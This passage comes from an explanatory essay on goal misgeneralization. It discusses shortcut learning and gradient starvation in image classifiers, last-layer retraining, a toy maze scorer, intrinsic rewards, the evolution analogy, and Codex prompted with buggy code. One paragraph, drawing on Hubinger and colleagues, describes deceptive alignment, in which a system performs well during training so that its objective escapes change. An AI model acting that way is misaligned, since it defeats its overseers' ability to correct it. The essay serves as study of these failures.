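In another experiment, with five spheres, an agent trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether and scored 0. Following an expert therefore seems to have been a necessary step toward learning to experiment, at least with this training method. Having already taken that step could help an agent pass the quick-tuning test, because it knows how to follow, remember and move around, and would need only the last stage of the simpler agent's training. Nobody has reported how long this would take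 in the more difficult worlds.

#### Which failure it is

Two of the four conditions remain possible. The agent may never have learned to infer the correct order from its rewards, or it may have learned to but prioritized following its partner. It had little reason to distrust a partner, because the expert it followed in training was always right. Bhoopchand and colleagues report neurons that encode social information and goal states, but an agent could have such neurons without being able to infer a correct order from penalties.

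The classification also depends on what the intended goal requires. To stop losing points, the agent would only have to notice the penalties and stop following. This would have prevented the large losses, since the agent that trained without an expert avoided the spheres. But Shah and colleagues intended the agent to explore and find the correct order after its first penalty, which is much harder. Evidence that it could stop following would not show that it could explore and find the correct order.

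The example meets Shah and colleagues' own definition of goal misgeneralization if a little tuning would enable the agent to find the order. Otherwise, it is a capability failure by that definition, however skilfully the agent follows its partner, though it would still be goal misgeneralization under the looser definitions of Ngo and colleagues and of Langosco and colleagues.

Researchers could first test the agent in the same worlds without a partner. A high score would show that it can find the order and that the anti-expert leads it away from that order. If it scored low, they could train it briefly with no partner, or with a mixture of reliable and unreliable ones, and measure how quickly it improves. Shah and colleagues mention training with a wider range of partners as a possible remedy. The amount of training this required would also indicate whether the agent had been capable of the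 intended goal.

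## Image classifiers that learn a feature and do not rely on it

The score of the agent that followed an anti-expert doesn't show whether it could have found the right order on its own. An image classifier is easier to study because it only has to name what a picture shows. Researchers can pair any object with any background, see which one determines the classifier's answer, and then train a probe to test whether the network also encodes the other one.

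Shah and colleagues allow that some classifier failures can count as goal misgeneralization, such as that of a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and then labelled any picture with snow as a wolf. They describe the intended goal as detecting wolves, the misgeneralized goal as detecting snow, and the capability as "image feature detection". That capability is so broad that a network could have it and still be unable to tell a wolf from a husky, in which case it would fail their capability condition.

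Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because they consider capabilities and goals difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, they write, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. For a classifier, recognising the wolf is both the skill it needs and what its designers want it to do. Classifier experiments are therefore better evidence about what a network represents than about what its goal is.

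Researchers in this field use "core feature" for the feature that defines the label, such as the animal, and "shortcut" for one that only correlates with the label in training, such as the snow.

### How an easy feature starves a hard one

A network may fail to learn a core feature even though that feature predicts every label. The argument has four steps:

1. Two features predict the training labels equally well, but one is more available, that is, easier to extract.
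2. Training improves the network's use of the easy feature first.
3. The network now labels nearly all training images correctly and with confidence, so its training error is close to zero.
4. The gradient, which determines how much each weight changes, shrinks along with the error. Little of it remains to build a detector for the hard feature.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a version of this effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a general theory of it in *Gradient Starvation* (2021).

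An invented example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a network gives the correct label a score of m = E + H, where E comes from the easy feature and H from the hard one. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient for every weight contains the factor

1 / (1 + e^m),

which is the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong label. The network can read the easy feature directly, so E = 3w, with the weight w starting at 0. For the hard feature it needs a detector. Let H = p · q, where q is how strongly the detector responds and p is how much weight later layers give it. Both start at 0.1, and each grows in proportion to the other, so a weak detector improves slowly at first. Training time in the table is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, for very small steps.

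| Training time | E, with both features present | H, with both features present | Probability of the wrong label, with both features present | H, if the hard feature is the only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 3.73 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 4.85 | 0.029 | 0.0075 | 4.0 |

By time 15, the hard feature contributes 4.0 on its own, which is enough to classify almost perfectly, but only 0.03 alongside the easy feature. The gradient never reaches zero, but H would reach 1 only after a training time of more than 100 million. If a test image combines the two features in a new way, so that they point to different labels, the network gives about 99% probability to the easy feature's label.

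The result changes if the easy feature is sometimes wrong. Suppose it points to the wrong label in 5% of training images. A network that relies only on the easy feature does best by being 95% confident, which leaves an average error of 0.095 that only the hard feature can remove. At that rate, H reaches 1 at a time of roughly 25. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls images where the easy feature is wrong "bias-conflicting" and notes that a learner can use them to avoid the shortcut.

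Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by what happens at the end of training. If s_i is the strength of feature i, and z_j* is the trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

that is, if making feature i stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature j. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is slightly coupled. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights, and a "feature" in it is a mathematical direction that need not correspond to anything like snow.

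The researchers also tested the idea on handwritten digits. The network had to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, and each image was red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A normally trained network classified 23.7% of the test images correctly. The researchers then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that its gradient disappears. Accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. The new network had learned both colour and the shapes of the digits. The evidence that it had learned colour is that it did badly when colour was the only cue. The researchers chose its settings using the test images, so its accuracy is higher than one could expect if nobody had known about the shortcut.

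A more recent proof, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), shows that at the start of training in a simplified model, the network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if the shortcut is strong enough to make up for its imperfect correlation with the label. The proof does not show whether the network catches up on the core feature later.

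### Ease against reliability

Pezeshki and colleagues use "strength" to cover both how well a feature predicts the label and how easy it is to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two separately. They generated each example from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, and chose how often the sign of each number matched the label. They spread both numbers over an input of 100 values. To make the shortcut easier to extract, they multiplied its part of the input by a larger factor.

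Relying on a shortcut can be sensible if it carries information, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on it than a statistically optimal classifier would. The core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally accurate, networks favoured whichever feature was more available. They were still biased toward a shortcut that was right 85% of the time if it was 64 times as strong in the input as the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while networks without nonlinear units had little.

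Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule that a network with one nonlinear hidden layer relies more on the feature with the larger product a · μ. Here a is how strongly the feature appears in the input, and μ increases with how often the feature is right. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. By this rule, the network relies more on the less reliable feature once that feature appears more than about 1.24 times as strongly as the other.

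A feature in an image can be more available simply because it is bigger. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, and a standard image network relied more on the larger object's colour even when it predicted the label less reliably. Networks trained on photographs of birds behaved similarly. When the bird and background were associated with different labels, the networks became more accurate if the bird was made larger or if patches or colour were removed from the background.

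However, a feature's availability and reliability may not be fully separable in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability with a different method and found that it increased as the shortcut became better correlated with the label. The paper also reports that its measure can miss a second shortcut that the network learns later than the first.

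### What training leaves in the network

These results concern which feature a network relies on, not whether it represents the other feature. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) studied the second question with probes. Each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours, with one of ten textures. In each experiment, the network learned to classify seven values of one feature, and Hermann and Lampinen then used a probe to test whether each feature could be read from the upper layers.

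A probe could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, and shape and texture well above chance. Training the network on one feature made that feature easier to decode and the others harder, though accuracy on the others usually stayed above chance.

The researchers then trained networks on data in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks always came to represent one feature much better than the other. They represented colour better than shape and shape better than texture, the same order as in untrained networks. In some layers, a probe read the less well represented feature less accurately than it had before training, even though that feature predicted every label. Starvation explains why a network doesn't build a detector for a feature, but here training also removed some of the information about the feature that the network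 had started with.

A second experiment used strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 contained a feature that a single layer can extract, and the other 16 contained one that requires a more complex computation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks preferred the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. The probe could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. The probe could still recover individual digits from the hard half with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept some information about those digits but not the combination of them that predicted the label.

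This is good evidence that a network can lack a usable representation of a feature even when its input contains the feature and its architecture can compute it. But the networks were small, and the strings provided only 256 training examples.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with more realistic images. Their main test uses Waterbirds, a set of images that each combine a photographed bird with a land or water background. The classifier has to label each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images.

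The researchers trained networks on several versions of this data. They measured accuracy for each combination of bird and background and reported the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. They then repeated the test with every background replaced by plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
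| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, and it usually misclassified such images when tested on them. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as any of the other networks. It had therefore learned the core feature, but it gave more weight to the background, which served as a shortcut.

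The network in the fourth row had no chance to learn the shortcut from these data, but it did about as badly on ordinary images as the network in the second row. Unfamiliar scenery can apparently disrupt a classifier without pushing it toward a particular answer, so a low score on mismatched images isn't enough to identify a shortcut.

A classifier's last layer takes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues then changed which features the network relied on by freezing the earlier layers and replacing the last layer with a new one, trained on a small set of images that contained each combination of bird and background equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had helped the network classify the common combinations.

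The frozen layers must already have carried the information about the birds, since nothing in them changed. The networks had been using that information to some extent, as the mouse had used its cheese detector, but they gave it too little weight. The scores one of these networks gave an image were close to the sum of the scores it gave the bird alone and the background alone.

Later work supports this reading. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigates why the method sometimes works even when the new images contain few mismatches. The gains came mainly from new data in which the combinations were better balanced than in the original training data. When the balance was the same, retraining gave no improvement. Hill and colleagues had first suspected the geometry of the features or the way the new layer learns, but their experiments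 did not support either explanation. Retraining on the new images thus changes which of the network's existing features the last layer relies on, and Hill and colleagues note that this can succeed only if the network has learned both features.

#### Networks that started from nothing

Unlike most game-playing agents, the Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have had bird detectors before they saw these pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut. The bottom half determined the label and showed either a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

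When the halves always matched in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. A retrained last layer could still classify the bottom half well for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When the halves matched in only 99% or 95% of the training images, it could classify the bottom half well for all three. This agrees with the numerical example, in which a few conflicting images are enough to keep the gradient from vanishing.

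The researchers added a control that complicates the result for the perfectly matched images. They trained networks on the top half alone, so these networks never saw a coat or a car, and then retrained the last layer on complete images. Accuracy was 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks that had seen the bottom half throughout training did clearly better only on the digits, at 99%. On clothes and vehicles they did about as well as the control networks, so they may have learned nothing about coats or cars from the bottom half.

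A new last layer can succeed by combining general-purpose features, such as edges, that the network learned for another task. Such a network contained the information, but it probably didn't have a coat detector.

### When retraining the last layer is not enough

If the new last layer performs well, the frozen network represented the core feature but gave it too little weight. Such a network very likely meets Shah and colleagues' capability condition, because fitting one layer to a small set of images takes far less training than learning the task from scratch. The Waterbirds failure is then goal misgeneralization, if classifiers can be said to have goals. If the new layer performs badly, training probably suppressed the core feature or never produced a detector for it. The vehicles are an example, at least when the halves always matched.

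Many networks learn a feature only partly. Image networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people mostly go by shape. When the two conflicted, the network that Kirichenko and colleagues studied followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised the figure to 34.0%. A network trained on such pictures from the start reached 81.4%. The original network evidently encoded some information about shape that it did not rely on, but much less than its architecture could have learned to use.

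A network can also perform poorly for reasons other than a missing feature. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained classifiers on earlier layers and found that those layers were often far more useful in new conditions than the second-to-last layer. The classifiers often did about as well as a retrained last layer, even when only that last layer was trained on data from the new conditions. A network may therefore detect the core feature in a middle layer and discard it in later ones. Researchers would have to search every layer before concluding that the feature is missing.

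Another possible cause is the way a network summarises an image. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) also leaves the trained layers frozen, but changes how the network combines features from different parts of the image. This can help separate a core feature from a shortcut elsewhere in the image. When the two overlap completely, the method offers little improvement over retraining the last layer. What the frozen layers have learned also limits its performance.

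### From classifiers to game agents

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxy goals partly because a proxy may use simpler features than the intended goal. CoinRun fits this explanation well because running right requires hardly any visual information beyond what the agent needs to survive, while the coin covers only a small part of the screen.

Variety also seems to affect image classifiers and CoinRun agents similarly. Mismatches in 1% of images were enough for the classifiers to learn about cars and trucks, and moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make the agents much better at fetching moved coins.

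The mechanism may also apply to agents, though the proofs concern classifiers. Once the CoinRun agent collects nearly every coin and its critic predicts this accurately, few outcomes are better or worse than expected, so training does little to teach the agent to detect coins. But an agent's training data depend on its behaviour, and its rewards can be rare. Langosco and colleagues suggest that some proxies are easier to learn because they give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. A classifier gets a label for every training image, so this difference in feedback does not arise.

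The ranking of features does not carry over from image classifiers to agents. Hermann and Lampinen's classifiers favoured colour over shape, but Brown and Young's maze agents generally favoured shape.

Researchers could apply the retraining test to the agent that ran past the coin by freezing its shared trunk and retraining only the actor's own layers in levels with moved coins. As with a probe, they would need an untrained trunk for comparison. If the agent learned to fetch coins much faster with the trained trunk than with the untrained one, the trained trunk probably carried useful information about coins when the agent ran past them. Failure would be harder to interpret than in a classifier, because the actor would have to learn new routes as well as which object to approach.

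## Targets the learner could not compute or had no concept of

Retraining one layer can show that a network learned a feature it did not rely on. Other learners could not have tracked their target with any training data, because their architecture could not compute it or they lacked the necessary concepts. Under Shah and colleagues' capability condition, these learners' failures are capability failures. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) instead treats such a limit as one way a system's goal can be wrong.

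"Risks from Learned Optimization" studies trained models that are themselves optimizers, meaning they search through possible actions or plans for those that score best on an objective they represent internally. The *base objective* is what training rewards, and the *mesa-objective* is what the model uses in its search. A model is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but differ elsewhere.

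A model's objective can differ from the base objective through proxy alignment, in which the model pursues something that went along with the base objective in training. It can also differ through approximate alignment, in which the two objectives are nearly the same function and differ only because the model cannot represent the base objective exactly. Hubinger and colleagues write that a model unable to represent the base objective faithfully can at best be approximately aligned, and they expect the same when an exact representation is possible but difficult. A larger network is less likely to have this problem, but they think it is also more likely to become an optimizer.

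Hubinger and colleagues differ from Shah and colleagues in what they compare. Hubinger and colleagues compare two objectives and count any difference between them as misalignment, whatever its cause. Shah and colleagues compare what the model did with what it could have done after a little tuning. If a model comes as close to its base objective as its architecture allows but still falls short, it is misaligned under Hubinger and colleagues' framework but lacks a capability under Shah and colleagues'.

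Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, take a similar view to Hubinger and colleagues. They argue that approximation, estimation and optimization errors guarantee that trained models deviate from the intended objective, however well developers specify it. In the usual statistical sense, estimation error comes from limited data, and optimization error from training that stops short of the best available settings. Only approximation error concerns representation, since it would remain with unlimited data and perfect training.

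### A scorer that cannot rank its targets

A very small learner can illustrate approximation error. Suppose that each object in a maze has a colour c and a shape s, both either 0 or 1. The target is any object with exactly one of the two features, so (1,0) and (0,1) are targets, while (0,0) and (1,1) are not. The agent gives each object the score

ac + bs

and walks to the object with the highest score. Training can change only the weights a and b.

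No choice of weights ranks both targets above both non-targets. The targets score a and b, and the non-targets score 0 and a + b, so each pair adds up to a + b. If each target scored higher than each non-target, the targets' sum would be higher. Adding a constant to every score doesn't help, because it raises both sums equally.

During training, each maze contains one target and one blank object, (0,0). The agent chooses correctly every time if its weights a and b are both positive, and training pushes them in that direction. In the test, the other object is sometimes (1,1) instead of (0,0). Since a + b is larger than either weight alone, the agent then goes to (1,1) every time.

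Retuning the weights cannot repair this. The table shows what the agent needs in each kind of test maze.

| Objects in the maze | Weights that give the right choice |
|---|---|
| (1,0) and (0,0) | a > 0 |
| (0,1) and (0,0) | b > 0 |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | b < 0 |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | a < 0 |

Any nonzero weights satisfy exactly two of the four conditions. If the four kinds of maze are equally common, no choice of weights does better than chance.

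A product term solves the problem. With the score

ac + bs + dcs,

the weights a = b = 1 and d = −2 give both targets a score of 1 and both non-targets a score of 0.

But including this term from the start would not have prevented the failure. No object in training has both features, so the product cs is always 0 and d never affects a score. If d starts at 0, training never changes it, and the agent behaves exactly like the simpler one in every maze. So the missing term explains why retuning cannot help the simpler agent, but not why the agent learned to go to (1,1).

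The remedy for the agent with the product term is to train it on mazes that contain (1,1). Hubinger and colleagues consider a general version, in which training includes, for each objective that is easier to reach than the base objective, a situation where the two disagree. They note that if how easy an objective is to reach depends only on its length in bits, providing these situations becomes exponentially harder as the base objective gets more complex. A 10-bit objective has about a thousand shorter alternatives, and a 20-bit one has about a million.

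#### Verdicts on the scorer

The published definitions classify the two agents as follows.

| Definition | Agent without the product term | Agent whose product term stayed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Langosco and colleagues, formal version | Goal misgeneralization, if a goal explains its paths better than a fixed rule | Same |
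| Friedl and colleagues | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Shah and colleagues | Capability failure | Goal misgeneralization |
| Codex developers | Conditions not met | Conditions probably met |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Approximate alignment at best | Proxy alignment |

Both agents walk competently to the object with the most features, which is enough to count as goal misgeneralization for Ngo and colleagues. Friedl and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy that uses the same observations. Both agents observe colour and shape, which are enough to identify every target, so both fall far short of the best policy in mazes that contain (1,1). The erased-coin agent did not fall far short, because no policy with its observations could have done much better.

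Shah and colleagues' definition separates the agents because tuning d alone repairs one of them, while no tuning repairs the simpler one. The Codex definition separates them for a related reason. Tuning could make the simpler agent choose correctly in any one kind of maze, but not in every kind. That would require the same feature to count for an object in some mazes and against it in others, and with fixed weights each feature always counts the same way.

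However, whether the simpler agent counts as capable depends on the test. If every test maze contained all four objects and the agent only had to reach one target, weights of a = 1 and b = −1 would suffice, because (1,0) would score highest. The agent would pass the capability condition in these mazes, although it still could not rank the objects correctly.

Whether the agent can represent the target also depends on which parts of the agent are held fixed. With a = b = 1, the simpler agent's scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so an observer could identify the targets as the objects that score exactly 1. The agent contains this information but cannot use it, because its rule always selects the highest score. If an engineer changed the rule to "choose the score closest to 1", the agent would succeed without a product term. Under the existing rule, it does not represent the target in the sense of having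 a state that can guide its behaviour.

### Agents that earn more with a different reward

The scorer learned a proxy goal because its training mazes did not distinguish the proxy from the target. A designer may also have reason to give a limited agent a proxy deliberately. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) searched for the rewards that make an agent score highest on a separate measure they call fitness, which in their experiments is the number of times the agent eats.

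One experiment takes place in a 6 by 6 grid with boxes in two of its corners. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after the box starts to open. An open box closes with probability 0.1 on each step. The agent knows nothing about the boxes at first and has only 10,000 steps to learn and eat, so its main limit is time.

The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating and, to a lesser extent, opening boxes, and agents trained with it ate more than those trained with the best function that rewarded eating alone. An agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited by one box until it closed. An agent trained with the better reward ran back and forth between the boxes, which yields more food in most of the grids.

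In a variant with 20,000 steps, no food appeared during the first half. The best reward still encouraged opening boxes, so the agent had already learned to find and open them by the time food appeared.

#### A worm the agent cannot see

The other experiment limits what the agent can represent. A 3 by 3 grid has three corridors that end on the right, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent observes its own position and whether it is hungry, and it can see the worm only when they are on the same square.

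An agent that remembered which ends it had checked since its last meal could rule them out and so narrow down the worm's location. But this agent plans with a model that treats the current observation as a complete description of the situation, so it cannot keep track of the ends it has checked.

Singh and colleagues combined two rewards. One was for having just eaten. The other was

1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action last taken two steps ago earns 0.5, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9. The table shows the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, over 200 runs.

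| Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 (random behaviour) | 60.5 |
| 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating had exactly the goal its designers intended, but did much worse than an agent that moved at random. Its model predicted food where the agent had found food before, and in most runs the agent got stuck. The reward for neglected actions made the agent search the corridors systematically, though it did not correct the model's predictions about the worm.

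Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared these agents with one that does keep track of the corridor ends it has checked. Over 200,000 steps, that agent ate 0.115 worms per step, while the agent with the best combined reward ate 0.075. The proxy therefore let a limited agent eat about two-thirds as many worms as an agent without the limit.

Another version of the experiment varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. The agent could see the worm, but it needed to plan up to eight steps ahead to reach it from anywhere in the grid. An agent that cannot plan at all acts randomly with any reward. At depths between zero and eight, the best combined reward helped a great deal, and in some cases it helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning. At a depth of eight or more, no reward did better than rewarding only eating.

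#### Whether the proxy is a mistake

If a limited agent earns more of the intended reward by pursuing a proxy than by pursuing the intended goal, then training that selects the proxy has succeeded. Singh and colleagues describe compensating for such limits as a major function of these additional rewards. Replacing the foraging agent's reward with the intended one would make the agent perform worse.

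A proxy reward that compensates for an agent's limits can hurt its performance once those limits are removed. Suppose the foraging agent later received sensors that showed it every worm and a planner that could use them. Its reward would still give neglected actions a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147, so it would presumably spend much of its time revisiting neglected places and eat fewer worms than it could. This is an inference from the weights, because Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward for each planning depth and did not transfer one from a limited agent to a more capable one.

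Singh and colleagues' results apply less directly to the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. They searched through reward functions and gave each agent the one being tested. The CoinRun agent was always rewarded for getting the coin, and any other goal arose within its network. It also had no comparable limit to compensate for. Agents of the same kind learned to fetch the coin when some training levels put it in unusual places, so their networks could represent it.

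### Food, love and genetic fitness

Human evolution selected for genetic fitness in creatures that had no concept of it. Fitness means how well an individual's genes spread, including the copies that relatives pass on. Even people who have learned the concept mostly pursue other things, such as food and love. Langosco and colleagues give this as an example of proxy goals, and Hubinger and colleagues use it to explain how a learned objective can differ from the objective used to select it.

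#### The argument from the missing concept

Hubinger and colleagues argue that early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA exists or how their actions related to their genetic fitness. To pursue fitness itself, they would have needed an inborn model of both. Such a model would take a lot of information to specify, while a desire for food or an aversion to pain can be simple because it relates directly to what a person senses.

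Even with the model, people would have had to work out what promotes fitness in each situation. Without an inborn aversion to pain, a child would avoid stubbing its toe only after realising that an injury might slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a mathematical version of the argument. An individual can accept or reject an option, such as a meal that is risky to obtain. Accepting leads to success, which means surviving long enough to reproduce, with probability p, and rejecting leads to it with probability q. For reproduction, the best rule is to accept if

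Δ = p − q > 0.

The individual doesn't know Δ and has only an estimate, δ. It values success at 1 and may also value the act of eating itself, by an amount y, so it accepts if

y + δ > 0.

If the estimate is always right, the best value of y is zero, and the individual should care only about success. If the estimates are flawed, some other value of y is generally better. For example, suppose an individual always underestimates the benefit of a meal by 0.1, so that δ = Δ − 0.1. With y = 0, it turns down meals that would raise its chance of success by less than ten percentage points. With y = 0.1, it makes the right choice every time, because liking food for its own sake exactly offsets the underestimate.

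Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why evolution did not just produce better estimates. Mutations can easily make a desire stronger or weaker, and selection keeps whatever strength works best. Mutations have a far harder time producing a brain that knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and that the chance depends on the partner's age and health.

The individual in this model already values success but lacks accurate knowledge of what leads to it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a larger gap, in which people had no concept of genes. But early humans could see their own children and presumably had a concept of them. A desire to have as many surviving descendants as possible would have come close to genetic fitness without any knowledge of DNA. If selection nevertheless favoured other desires, the lack of a concept of genes cannot be the whole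 explanation, and the lack of knowledge about what leads to success probably explains much of why it did.

The slides *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) treat natural selection as a principal that chooses what an individual values, where the principal and the individual each have only part of the relevant information. They conclude that the value people attach to an action does not depend only on how much it adds to fitness. One implication they draw is that people sacrifice offspring for other goods.

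#### The reply that the concept changed little

People did not switch to pursuing fitness once they acquired the concept, which suggests that lacking it was not the only reason they pursued proxies. Hubinger and colleagues observe that people tend not to place explicit value on how common their genes become in the population, and they mention the decision not to have children as a possible example of acting against fitness. They also point out that humans eventually discovered the process that produced them. Together, these remarks amount to a reply to the argument from the missing concept, though Hubinger and colleagues don't present them as one.

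The reply shows that a missing concept does not explain why people keep their proxy goals today, but it leaves open whether the missing concept explains how they got them. In the meal example, suppose that the individual studies nutrition until its estimates are perfect. Its inborn liking for food, y, originally made up for its ignorance, but y stays at 0.1 because learning changes only the estimate δ. The individual therefore now accepts any meal for which Δ is greater than −0.1, including some that reduce its chance of success.

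This also affects how the capability condition applies to people. Someone who understands reproduction and chooses to have no children could presumably have had them, so the choice fits Shah and colleagues' description of goal misgeneralization. For people who had no concept of genes, whether the description fits would depend on how quickly they could have learned the concept. Students today learn the basic idea in a few lessons. If earlier people had much the same brains, they resembled the fast-learning agent, which lacked a coin detector but needed little training to develop one.

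#### Whether evolution is a fair comparison

One objection is that evolution is a poor model of how AI systems train. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. They also note that training sets a network's weights directly, while evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly. Much of their argument about how demanding an inborn model of fitness would be depends on this DNA bottleneck.

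Another difference between evolution and training weakens the reply more than the original argument. People have known about genes for little more than a century, so natural selection has had only a few generations to act on people who have the concept. A network that forms a concept halfway through training may then receive many thousands of updates, each of which can change what it pursues. Human goals have hardly changed since genes were discovered, but this is therefore weak evidence about such a network.

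A separate objection is that nobody designed humans to spread their genes, so evolution had no intended goal from which human desires could depart. Hubinger and colleagues say only that evolution selects for genetic fitness "to a first approximation", and Samuelson and Swinkels put quotation marks around "evolution's" when they write about its point of view. In their model, evolution has the same result as maximising the probability of success, but they note that this depends on a simple environment in which one individual's success is unaffected by how common other types are.

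If evolution has no goal, human desires are not literally an example of goal misgeneralization, since every definition of the term refers to an intended goal or a training objective. The argument about limited knowledge still holds, because it requires only a process that keeps some variants and discards others. The foraging experiment supports this argument without relying on evolution, since its designers did have a goal and their agent still did better with a different one.

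### Ability that arrives late

A learner may be unable to represent its target when its goals form and become able to do so later. Hubinger and colleagues think this order may be common in training. Pursuing a proxy requires a model of how actions affect the proxy, and pursuing the base objective may also require a model of how the proxy relates to that objective. Training that improves a network in small steps will tend to first build the parts that are useful on their own. They therefore expect a system to become competent at pursuing proxies and then, possibly, to become better aligned.

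*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls it plausible that, with enough training in sufficiently varied environments, a system will eventually have to represent the base objective in full. This may happen through *internalization*, in which training changes the system's own objective until it matches the base objective. It may also happen through *modelling*, in which the system learns about the base objective as part of its knowledge of the world, and its own objective can stay as it was. For example, people who have read about genetics have modelled fitness without internalizing it.

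A system could also end up with an objective that refers to its own knowledge, so that it pursues whatever it understands the base objective to be. This can happen only after the system has formed a concept of the base objective, since the objective would otherwise have nothing to refer to.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system that models the base objective early. If its own objective extends beyond the current round of training, and it expects training to change that objective whenever it performs badly, it has a reason to perform well until the threat of change has passed. They call this deceptive alignment. Training then has little effect on the system's objective, because that objective no longer influences its results. Whether a system becomes deceptively aligned depends partly on whether it discovers the base objective before training corrects its own. They describe this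 analysis as speculative.

If a system gains the ability to represent the target only after training has ended, training can no longer push its objective toward that target. Brown and Young's maze agents kept valuing features of their first goal through millions of steps of training on another, which suggests that early goals can persist even when training continues.

Gaining an ability can also make behaviour worse. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist, so it cleans well. When it learns that the dirt still exists elsewhere, it stops cleaning. Its objective was wrong from the start, but it had behaved as intended because of its false belief.

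Shah and colleagues' capability condition concerns only what a system can do in the new situation, so a system can meet it despite having lacked the capability earlier. A mistake can therefore be reclassified without any change in behaviour. Suppose an engineer waits until the simpler colour-and-shape agent has finished training and then adds a product term with d = 0. Every score stays the same, and the agent still walks to (1,1). Its mistake was a capability failure before the change but counts as goal misgeneralization afterwards, because a little training on d would now correct it.

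## Language models that could or could not tell what was true

The colour-and-shape agent has so few weights that researchers can work out what it can compute. A large language model has billions of weights, so they usually change the prompt and compare the model's outputs instead. The intended goal often involves a property of text, such as whether a program works or a statement is true.

### Codex after buggy examples

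Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested whether Codex writes the best code it can. Each problem described a Python function in words, and the researchers ran the model's code against tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as counting one step too few. Code like this often runs without an error message but returns the wrong answer.

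They then gave Codex a prompt with three solved problems and a new one to solve. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy. Another version of the prompt had no solved problems, and some prompts told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. The researchers ran the comparison on 158 problems.

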